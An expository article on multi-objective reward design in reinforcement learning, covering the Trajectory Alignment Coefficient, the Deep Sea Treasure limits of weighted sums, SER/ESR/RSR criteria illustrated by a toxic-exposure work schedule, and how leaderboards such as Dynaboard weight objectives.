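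Trial and error causes trouble outside driving too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a task on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The experts had to choose a learning algorithm and set four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Even on this small task, 53% wrote a function whose best policy was not the one they wanted. In addition, 68% *overfitted*, meaning that their function worked well with the algorithm or settings they had chosen but worse than another function when these were changed. Many experts had set each reward according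 to how good that situation seemed, although the agent maximises its total reward across all steps.

The driving results describe research systems from before 2021, and the counts should not be applied to cars now on the road. The design habits behind those results have persisted, however. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists among the field's problems how papers combine objectives and their disregard for the driving situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current systems typically use a weighted sum, and *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) notes that most earlier research relied on expert knowledge to set the weights.

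### Checking the weights against a person's ranking

A designer can test a reward function before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's ranking of several drives with the reward function's ranking of the same drives. If P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is

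(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties and Y those that only the person ties. Without ties, this is simply (P − Q)/(P + Q). It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change it.

In their example, a successful drive has a utility of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected utility of 4, so the function ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably reverse these two and agree on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient gives this dangerous disagreement the same weight as a trivial one. If the person had ranked only the three certain outcomes, the coefficient would have been a perfect 1. It therefore works best when the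 list includes risky policies, and it does not replace calculating kilometres per collision.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the grid with food and water. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. Without the coefficient, they chose the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings.

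The reward values were hard to judge by inspection. One function gave −0.2 to an agent that was both hungry and thirsty, 0.2 if it was only hungry, 0.5 if it was only thirsty and 1 if it was neither. Agents trained with it avoided hunger for only about 1 step in 200, even though the order looks sensible. An agent can collect 0.2 again and again by staying at the water and drinking. The alternative gave the same four states −0.4, −0.5, 0 and 1, which looks odd because it penalizes hunger alone more than hunger with thirst. Its agents averaged 44 steps without hunger.

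The study was small, and the ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, the same measure that decided which function was better. The participants thus had a reliable ranking, which a real designer may not have. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), based the ranking on one person's judgements of video clips instead. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. These averages are rough because each group had only five or six designers. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

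The same paper therefore uses a computer to search for weights that agree with people's comparisons. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the standard function gives overtaking and avoiding collisions a weight of 0.5 each, comparisons that favoured aggressive driving produced weights of 2.7 for overtaking and almost nothing for avoiding collisions. Comparisons that favoured timid driving produced 0 and 2.4. The resulting cars drove differently, and the timid ones finished further back. However, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicts which agents people will prefer only when there are enough comparisons, and that its own experiments, with ten comparisons per round and at most four rounds, had probably collected too few.

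### Choosing the objectives before the weights

Adjusting the weights in a reward function can't make up for a missing objective. Leaving out passengers' comfort gives it a weight of zero, so the car can brake and accelerate harshly without penalty. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), which describes a driving planner, changing the weights had only a minor effect on benchmark performance, while removing an objective caused a noticeable drop.

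Two objectives can also overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a function that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Damage to the car then counts twice, and neither weight alone shows how much that damage matters. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, and counting repairs only once.

Even an obvious measure may fail to capture its objective. Suppose a designer measures progress as the fraction of the route that the car completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would get the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi, but no weight on this measure can reflect that preference.

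The procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) begins with the objectives. In a step that draws on Keeney's later work, the designer lists everything the agent should do and keeps asking why each item matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost" and "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each objective, such as the trip's length in seconds, and draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others. An algorithm picks the lowest-cost set that covers all the measurements the designer cares about. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its causes are covered, so the reward function need not include both a cause and its effect. This removes overlaps only if the diagram is right, and an unlisted cause could leave out part of an objective.

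The procedure sets the weights by asking a person to compare imaginary trips. Suppose only time and money matter, and the person would rather save ten minutes than 4 dollars. A minute must then be worth more than 40 cents. If the person would rather save 8 dollars than ten minutes, a minute must be worth less than 80 cents, and the next question might compare ten minutes with 6 dollars. With more objectives, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the algorithm picks questions that rule out a large share of them whatever the answer. For n objectives, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n times the logarithm of the precision required.

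The algorithm skips any question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can't contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the procedure can't detect a mistake, and one careless answer may permanently rule out the right weights. Keeney's analysts asked extra questions to catch such mistakes. The procedure also assumes that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences. Its designers report no experiments.

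Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a related method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Language models propose the objectives, and the weights come from comparisons between imaginary outcomes that differ on at most two objectives. In one experiment, a language model made the comparisons after reading a description of what the stakeholder wanted. On one version of an insulin-dosing task, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the resulting function and the intended one was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote a reward function directly from the same description. On one version of a traffic task, writing the function directly worked better. No people took part in these comparisons, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imaginary outcomes that may be physically impossible.

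## Deep Sea Treasure and the policies no weights can rank first

A designer cannot always get the policy they want by adjusting the weights of a weighted sum, because some policies do not rank first under any weights, even though no other policy dominates them. The all-rounder assistant B was one of these. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued early on that combining rewards into one number is a fundamentally limited way to find undominated policies. Vamplew and others later proposed Deep Sea Treasure, a small test problem in which these limits are easy to calculate.

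### Ten treasures and two winners

A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten squares wide and eleven deep. It moves one square at a time, with no randomness, and the trip ends when it reaches one of ten treasures on the seabed. The objectives are the value of the treasure and the time taken, which counts as −1 per step. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) prove that bumping into the seabed or running out of time always leads to a dominated result, so only the shortest routes to the ten treasures are worth considering.

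*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanazawa and Gupta, 2023) lists the original treasure values as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The shortest routes to them take 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17 and 19 steps, respectively. More valuable treasures always take longer to reach, so none of the ten routes dominates another.

Suppose a step costs as much as c points of treasure. A linear utility then ranks the routes by treasure − c × steps, where c is the time weight divided by the treasure weight. The treasure worth 50 beats the nearest one if 50 − 14c > 1 − c, which requires c to be below 49/13, or about 3.8. It beats the farthest one if 50 − 14c > 124 − 19c, which requires c to be above 74/5 = 14.8. No value of c meets both conditions, and the other middle treasures have the same problem:

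| Treasure | Steps | Beats the nearest if c is below | Beats the farthest if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 9 | 1.9 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 13 | 1.9 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 14 | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 4.6 | 25.0 |

The nearest and farthest treasures tie when c is 123/18, or about 6.8, which corresponds to a treasure weight of about 0.128. The submarine should always go to the farthest treasure if the weight is higher than that, and to the nearest if it is lower.

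In 2013, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with eleven treasure weights from 0 to 1. The linear agents found only these two treasures. Seven of the weights led to one and four to the other, as the arithmetic predicts. (The agents discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, which moves the tie to a treasure weight of about 0.30.)

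### The convex hull

Each route can be plotted as a point, with treasure on the horizontal axis and time, as a negative number, on the vertical axis. The points run from (1, −1) to (124, −19), and the eight in between lie below the straight line joining these two. On that line, a treasure of 50 would take about 8 steps to reach, but the submarine needs 14.

For fixed weights, all points with the same linear utility lie on a straight line, and changing the weights tilts the line. The winner is the last point the line touches as it slides towards higher utility. That point must be a corner of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points, unless the line lies along an edge, in which case the points on that edge tie. A point inside the hull can never be the only winner, whatever the weights.

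A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best one for every linear utility. In the original Deep Sea Treasure it has only two members. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore uses a redrawn map, on which each of the ten treasures is best for about 10% of the weights. Kanazawa and Gupta describe a version with treasure values from 0.7 to 23.7, in which the first two extra steps add 7.5 points and the last two add 1.3. Because the returns diminish in this way, a weighted sum can rank the middle treasures first. In the original, the last two steps add 50 points, so a submarine that has come that far should usually go on.

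MO-Gymnasium, a standard software library, uses a convex map for *Deep Sea Treasure* by default. An agent that finds every treasure on that map with a weighted sum may still miss most of the treasures on the original map.

### Mixing A and C

A designer who can't get the desired trade-off from one policy may be able to get it by alternating between two. Suppose a company randomly assigns half its conversations to assistant A (90, 40) and half to C (35, 90). The average scores are (62.5, 65), which dominate B's (62, 62). The equal-weight product and Chebyshev functions ranked B above A and C, but they rank the mixture above B if the company applies them to the average scores.

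The same trick works for the submarine. If it tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the nearest and farthest treasures, it averages 62.5 points in 10 steps, which is better on both objectives than 50 points in 14 steps. For each of the eight routes in between, some mixture of these two dominates it. More generally, Rădulescu and colleagues note that when random policies are allowed, mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set cover every undominated trade-off. A weighted sum still can't determine the proportions, because it never ranks a mixture of A and C above both of them. At the safety weight where A and C tie, every mixture of them ties too.

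B is therefore worth choosing only if mixing is impossible or unacceptable. Mixing is impossible when the choice is made only once. Mexico City could have tossed a coin between two airport plans, but it would have ended up with one of them, not their average. Mixing also helps little if a designer cares about each conversation rather than the average, since every user gets either a rather unsafe assistant or a rather unhelpful one.

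Mixing may also fail because people react to it. Someone looking for a dangerous answer could keep opening new conversations until A replies, so the company's protection against that person would be A's 40 rather than the average of 65. Other users may object that a coin toss decided how much help they got. Kanazawa and Gupta add that people who deploy trained agents often prefer deterministic policies because random ones are unpredictable and make quality assurance harder. In these cases, B is a serious option that no weighted sum will rank first.

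### How Chebyshev utility reaches the middle

The weighted Chebyshev function can rank the middle treasures first because it scores each candidate only by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which is called its distance. In this example, the ideal point is (124, −1), which combines the largest treasure with the shortest trip, and the weights are 0.15 for treasure and 0.85 for time. The treasure worth 50 falls short by 74 points and 13 steps, so its distance is the larger of 0.15 × 74 = 11.1 and 0.85 × 13 = 11.05. The distance is 13.6 for the treasure worth 74, 15.3 for the farthest and 18.45 for the nearest. The treasure worth 50 has the smallest distance of all ten, so it ranks first.

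Changing the weights can change which treasure ranks first. Tu and colleagues cite a general result that, given a suitable ideal point, every undominated candidate ranks first under some choice of Chebyshev weights, whatever the shape of the hull.

These weights can be hard to find. With this ideal point, the treasure worth 24 comes first only for treasure weights between 0.100 and 0.115, and the five nearest treasures all need weights of 0.1 or less. Trying weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would find at most five of the ten treasures, even with perfect calculation. The useful weights are bunched together because treasure varies by 123 points and time by only 18 steps. If both scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same eleven weights find seven treasures, or eight counting a tie.

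### Why the usual learning rule can fail

Most of these agents use *Q-learning*. For each action in each situation, the agent stores an estimate of the total reward still to come. After each step, it updates that estimate using the reward it just received and its estimate for the best next action. This update is based on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation under the best policy equals the next reward plus the value of what follows.

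A weighted sum fits this rule because the utility of a whole trip is the utility of the rewards so far plus the utility of the rewards to come. The rewards so far add the same amount to every remaining option, so the agent can ignore them. Under a Chebyshev function, the best next action may depend on the rewards so far.

Suppose the submarine has the weights from the example above and has travelled ten steps, to a point four steps above the treasure worth 50. From there, the treasure worth 74 is seven steps away and the farthest treasure, worth 124, is nine. If the agent applies the utility function only to the rewards to come, it compares (50, −4), (74, −7) and (124, −9). Their distances from the ideal point are 11.1, 7.5 and 6.8, so it heads for the farthest treasure. The whole trip then takes 19 steps and has a distance of 15.3, which is worse than the 11.1 it would have had by stopping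 at the treasure worth 50.

Telling the agent how many steps it has used would solve the problem here, but the agent would then have to learn what to do in many more situations. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) acknowledges that nobody has proved that Q-learning with a Chebyshev function finds the best policy, though it reports that the method can do well in practice. In the 2013 experiment, the method found eight of the ten treasures.

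In another result from 2013, the Chebyshev agent reached six different treasures over the course of training, even though the treasure weight was fixed at 0.6. Van Moffaert and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a robot could learn several policies without anyone changing its weights. But it is a defect for a designer who uses weights to state priorities, because the agent's behaviour doesn't settle on the one trade-off the designer specified.

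Randomness in the environment adds further difficulties. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) traces them partly to Q-learning's step-by-step decisions and examines how much noisy estimates add to them.

### The 2025 comparison

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, November 2025) compared Q-learning with a linear function, Q-learning with a Chebyshev function, and Pareto Q-learning. Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014, stores a set of undominated value vectors for each situation and action. It needs no weights during training, so the user can choose among the learned policies afterwards.

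On the original Deep Sea Treasure, Shah and Jeewa trained separate linear and Chebyshev agents for each of eleven evenly spaced weights, with 400,000 steps per agent. They repeated everything ten times and averaged the results. They counted the treasures and also measured *hypervolume*, the area of the region that is dominated by the value vectors of the policies found and bounded below by a deliberately bad reference point.

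| Method | Treasures found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Q-learning | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev Q-learning | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| All ten routes | 10 | 801.8 |

The linear agents reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume with only two treasures, so a high hypervolume does not mean that a user has much choice. The Chebyshev agents found far fewer treasures than the eight found in the 2013 study, although both studies used the same discount factor and similar weights, so details of training evidently matter as well as the utility function. Shah and Jeewa also saw the linear and Chebyshev agents find some treasures early in training and later lose them.

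Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure worth 24, and discounting makes the route to that treasure dominated. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it is worth only 6.78 after 13 steps, while the treasure worth 16 is worth 6.89 after 9 steps. The method therefore found every route that was not dominated, which is a better result than the table shows. Discounting probably also explains why the Chebyshev agents of 2013 almost never went to the treasure worth 24. Van Moffaert and colleagues attributed their behavior to that treasure being one step from the treasure worth 50.

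The other test was Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal and each kind is an objective. Shah and Jeewa used 64 combinations of weights here, and the linear agents did better, finding 12 policies with a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 9 policies and 49.0 for the Chebyshev agents. A Chebyshev function can in principle reach more policies than a weighted sum, but the agent may fail to learn them. Nobody knows the full set of undominated policies for Four-Room, so it is unclear how many both methods missed.

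Shah and Jeewa recommend methods that learn a set of policies in one run. This makes sense for a designer who doesn't yet know the preference vector, but their experiment couldn't test it on the larger problem, Four-Room, because Pareto Q-learning's tables would have become too big. Neural networks may get around this. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes a method that recovered all ten treasures and that its developers also applied to a mining cart with continuously varying positions. A designer who would exchange treasure for time at one fixed rate doesn't need these methods, because the right choice is then either the nearest or the farthest treasure.

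## A toxic-exposure work schedule and the choice of when to apply utility

The company that split its conversations evenly between assistants A (90, 40) and C (35, 90) got average scores of (62.5, 65). If its utility function is the lower of the two scores, the utility of these averages is 62.5. If the company instead calculates the utility of each conversation first, it gets 40 for A and 35 for C, which average 37.5. Assistant B (62, 62) has a utility of 62 either way, so it ranks just below the mixture by the first calculation and far above it by the second.

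### Three criteria

Let r₁, r₂, … be the reward vectors at each step and G their total over one run of the policy, such as a trip or a month of work. E stands for the average over all possible runs. A designer can rank policies in three ways:

| Criterion | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarised expected returns (SER) | u(E[G]) | utility of the average result |
| Expected scalarised returns (ESR) | E[u(G)] | average utility of single results |
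| Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) | E[u(r₁) + u(r₂) + …] | utility of each step, summed |

With a weighted sum, the three are equal, because w·E[G] = E[w·G] = E[w·r₁ + w·r₂ + …]. The choice matters only when u is nonlinear. Keeney's analysts used ESR in Mexico City, since they calculated the utility of each possible outcome of a plan before averaging. (SER can rank a mixture above both of its parts, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory.)

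Mertens and colleagues match each criterion to a kind of situation. A company whose servers edit large numbers of videos every day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so SER fits. A patient goes through a treatment once and lives with that one outcome, so ESR fits. RSR suits harm that happens at once, such as injury in a car, where the risk rises steeply with the force of an impact and many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash.

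The right criterion also depends on what counts as one run. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) recommends SER for a power plant with a yearly pollution limit and ESR for one that is fined for each day it exceeds a limit. The ESR recommendation treats each day as a separate run. If a run lasts a year, each daily fine is the utility of a single step, and the criterion is RSR.

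ESR can favour the riskier option. Hayes and colleagues compare two lotteries under the utility function x₁² + x₂². The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 or (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.0, but the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because squaring makes the rare score of 10 very valuable.

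### Three employees and three tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can need all three criteria. In their example, a small company has three employees and three tasks that involve a toxic substance. Each employee does one task a day, and the company plans 30 days at a time. An employee with skill S who does a task with toxicity T receives a dose of

max(0, (1 − S)·T + ε),

where ε is random noise with a mean of zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

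| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each employee's dose is a separate objective, with a minus sign. Toxic effects typically rise slowly at low doses, then quickly, and then level off, so the utility functions are sums of S-shaped curves. If dᵢ is employee i's dose on one day and Dᵢ the total for the month, the functions are:

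daily utility = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(0.5(dᵢ − 25)))

monthly utility = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(0.02(Dᵢ − 400)))

An employee adds almost 1 to the sum at a low dose, exactly 0.5 at the threshold of 25 or 400, and almost nothing at a high dose. The daily function represents acute poisoning and is used under RSR. The monthly function scores each month's totals separately under ESR. Under SER, it scores the average totals over many months, which represent chronic exposure.

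Mertens and colleagues trained an agent for each criterion, and each learned a different schedule. The RSR agent mostly kept employees on the tasks that suited their skill. The ESR agent switched people around so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, although some daily doses exceeded 25. The SER agent rotated employees 1 and 2 to protect them and "sacrificed" employee 3, the least experienced.

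A fourth agent maximised the product of the three utilities, with the daily one averaged over the month. It used an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards the ones that score well. This agent gave employee 3 the most toxic task even more often than the SER agent did. (Mertens and colleagues add that they would not recommend this in practice.)

### What the parameters imply

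Part of the result follows from arithmetic. Dividing an employee's daily dose by 1 − S gives the toxicity of that day's task, and the three toxicities always add up to 105. Without noise, every schedule therefore satisfies

D₁/0.25 + D₂/0.40 + D₃/0.80 = 30 × 105 = 3,150.

If all three totals were 400 or less, the left side would be at most 3,100, so no schedule can keep everyone within the monthly threshold. Mertens and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the company needs more employees or better protection, and that an employer who looked only at ESR or RSR might not notice this.

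The formulas also give the utilities of particular schedules. The even rotation below matches tasks to skill for 6 days, swaps the tasks of employees 2 and 3 for 14 days, and swaps those of employees 1 and 2 for 10 days.

| Schedule | Monthly doses | Average daily utility | Monthly utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks matched to skill | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Employee 3 always on task 1, employee 1 on task 2 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
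| Even rotation | 413, 396, 408 | 2.68 | 1.42 |

The daily function ranks the skill-matched schedule first, while the monthly function ranks the sacrifice of employee 3 first. This supports the claim that different timescales can require different policies. But the sacrifice's ranking also depends on the shape of the utility function. Once employee 3 is far above 400, the curve is almost flat, so further exposure barely lowers utility. If the company instead used the lowest of the three employees' monthly utilities, the even rotation would rank first among the three schedules.

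The table also gives reason to doubt what the trained agents show. A schedule that keeps everyone near 400 has a monthly utility of about 1.4, so the ESR agent's schedule was not the best one under ESR. The product of the three utilities is about 10.9 for the skill-matched schedule and 7.9 for the sacrifice, yet the fourth agent learned something closer to the sacrifice. Adding the noise changes these numbers but not how the schedules rank. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm, with only three training runs, so the differences between the agents probably reflect the algorithms as well as the criteria. The contrast between SER and ESR is especially weak here because a fixed schedule produces nearly the same totals every month. The mixture of A and C separates them much more clearly.

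### The missing method

Mertens and colleagues expect such problems to be common. Radiation therapy must limit the damage to nearby organs in each session while delivering a total dose that kills the tumour, which combines RSR and ESR. A company may want a low average time per order but also fear bad reviews from the few customers who wait very long, which combines SER and ESR. Mertens and colleagues say that existing algorithms do not optimise utility on several timescales at once. They regard their evolution strategy as a stopgap and expect that a better method would learn whole distributions of rewards and totals, since averages discard information required to calculate ESR.

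*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. It maximises g(E[f(G)]), where f turns the total of each run into one or more utilities and g combines their averages. This objective is SER if f leaves the totals unchanged, and ESR if g just adds. A designer could include RSR by recording each day's utility as an extra reward. However, the method requires g to be *concave*, meaning that g of an average is never less than the average of g. The S-shaped curve is not concave above its threshold, so the method does not cover chronic exposure as Mertens and colleagues model it.

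### Games without an equilibrium

When several agents interact, the criterion can determine whether they settle on stable strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved that every finite game with single-number payoffs has one if the players may randomise. This also holds for vector payoffs under ESR, because replacing each vector with its utility before the game starts gives single-number payoffs. *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves with a small example that an equilibrium may not exist under SER.

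Two players each choose left, middle or right, which count as 0, 1 and 2. If their choices add up to s, both players receive the scores (4 − s, s). Player 1's utility is the sum of the squared scores, so this player wants lopsided results. Player 2's utility is the product of the scores, which is highest at (2, 2).

Under SER, player 2 can bring the average to (2, 2) whatever player 1 does, so any equilibrium must have this average. But player 1 can then gain by moving the average in either direction, so there is no equilibrium. Under ESR, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 always chooses middle and player 1 chooses left or right with equal probability. Each game then ends in (3, 1) or (1, 3), with utilities of 10 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

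In *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) prove that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility function is continuous and *quasiconcave*, meaning that a mixture of two vectors is never worse than the worse of the two. Player 1's sum of squares is not quasiconcave. They also show that a game can have equilibria under both criteria but none in common.

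Players may also use different criteria. In another of the paper's examples, a casual gym user cares about each workout and always runs, while an athlete cares about the average result over many workouts. The athlete gets (4, 1) for cardiovascular health and strength from running, and (1, 4) from lifting weights. If utility is the product of the two numbers, either workout alone has a utility of 4, but choosing each half the time gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), which has a utility of 6.25. An analyst who assumed ESR for both players would wrongly conclude that the athlete would do just as well by running every day.

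### Comparing distributions when u is unknown

Sometimes a designer knows only that u increases with every objective. Under SER, the designer can still rule out any policy whose average scores are Pareto-dominated by another's, but under ESR this can rule out the best policy. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, describe a patient choosing between two treatments, each scored on effectiveness and comfort. One gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first has better averages, (0.5, 0.5), but if the patient's utility is the product of the two scores, its expected utility is 0, while the second's is 0.2025.

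The designer therefore has to compare whole distributions. With one objective, X *first-order stochastically dominates* Y if, for every level, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed it. Anyone who prefers more then gets at least as much expected utility from X. For several objectives, Hayes et al. and Röpke et al. both use joint distribution functions. F_X(v) is the probability that X is at or below the vector v on every objective, and X dominates Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v. Röpke et al. also require X to strictly dominate Y on at least one objective considered alone.

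Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, states that everyone with a strictly increasing utility function prefers the dominating policy, and cites Röpke and colleagues for the proof. However, their theorem covers two objectives and also requires that ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0, meaning that an improvement on one objective is worth no more when the other is high than when it is low. The Director of Airports' function meets this condition because its K is negative, but the patient's utility function, which is a product, does not.

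Two imaginary assistants show why the condition matters. X is equally likely to score (92, 10) or (10, 92), and Y is equally likely to score (10, 10) or (90, 90). X dominates Y by the definition above, since Y is more likely to be low on both objectives at once and X's high scores are slightly higher. But under the equal-weight product, X's expected utility is about 30 and Y's is 50.

A comparison that holds for every increasing u must be stricter. Under the *usual stochastic order*, X must be at least as likely as Y to land in every set of outcomes that includes all improvements on its members. X fails this test for the set of outcomes with at least 90 on both objectives, which Y reaches half the time and X never reaches. *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions* (2013) notes that this order implies the comparison of joint distribution functions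 but is generally stronger.

Even the weaker comparison leaves many candidate policies. Röpke and colleagues tested it on random problems with 15 states, four actions and at most seven steps. Their algorithm returned an average of 639 policies that no other policy dominated in this sense. Only about 3% of these also had undominated average scores.

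## Dynaboard, Artificial Analysis and rankings of AI models with stated weights

Comparisons that hold for every utility function can leave hundreds of candidates unranked. A public leaderboard of AI models has to rank every model, so its operator must choose a preference vector, and some operators publish theirs. Dynaboard, which Facebook AI launched in 2021, offered default weights and let visitors change them. The testing company Artificial Analysis sets the weights itself and revises them several times a year.

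### Exchange rates inferred from the models

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaderboard for four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. It scored each model on five objectives: accuracy, throughput (examples processed per second), memory, fairness and robustness. The fairness score was the share of a model's answers that stayed the same when the testers swapped gendered words or changed a name such as "James" to "Jamal". The robustness score was the share that stayed the same when they added typing errors or paraphrased the text. The leaderboard subtracted memory use from a fixed limit, so that models using less memory scored higher.

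These are the results for the review task:

| Model | Accuracy | Examples per second | Memory (GB) | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 7.50 | 4.80 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 8.95 | 4.14 | 93.87 | 77.81 | 70.11 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 7.12 | 9.06 | 93.44 | 77.99 | 69.32 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 10.24 | 2.04 | 93.34 | 78.44 | 68.73 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 8.83 | 6.04 | 93.49 | 72.75 | 66.81 |
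| Majority baseline | 35.93 | 35.14 | 1.07 | 100 | 100 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 32.54 | 1.69 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

The majority baseline is a program that always gives the most common answer.

Adding gigabytes to percentage points requires an exchange rate. Ma and colleagues had no data on what users would give up, so they estimated the rates from the models' results. They assumed that a typical user likes all the models equally, so any difference in accuracy must exactly offset the differences on the other objectives. For each objective, they sorted the models by accuracy and divided the difference on that objective between each pair of neighbours by their difference in accuracy, ignoring the sign. The average of these ratios is the *average marginal rate of substitution*, or AMRS.

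The six neighbouring pairs in the table give ratios of 0.28, 9.11, 2.71, 2.11, 0.28 and 0.04 GB of memory per point of accuracy. Their average is 2.42, so a point of accuracy is worth 2.42 GB. By the same calculation, it is worth 1.27 examples per second, 0.54 points of fairness or 1.09 points of robustness.

A model's Dynascore is then

Dynascore = Σ w_M × (score on M) / AMRS(M),

where the sum runs over the objectives M and the AMRS of accuracy is 1. By default, accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and the other four share the rest, with 0.125 each. Ma and colleagues chose this split because equal weights would favour useless models that are fast and tiny. The split also changes the exchange rates. Since accuracy has four times the weight of memory, a point of accuracy in the default Dynascore is worth 4 × 2.42, or about 9.7 GB, which is not the rate that the models supposedly revealed.

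The test results probably did not reveal any rate. The largest ratio, 9.11, comes from RoBERTa and T5, but RoBERTa is more accurate than T5 and also needs 4.92 GB less memory, so there is no trade-off between the two objectives. Ignoring the sign makes this improvement look like a trade-off at a very high rate. More fundamentally, test results cannot show what users want. Ma and colleagues defend the rates only as a starting point for users to adjust, and note that they work best when gains on one objective do come with losses on another.

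### When one more model changes the winner

Visitors to Dynaboard could change the weights and see how the ranking changed. In the published example, when a user shifts weight to throughput and memory, DeBERTa and RoBERTa keep the top two places, but FastText replaces T5 in third. FastText processes more than four times as many examples per second as T5. Weights of one third each on accuracy, throughput and memory closely reproduce the published scores.

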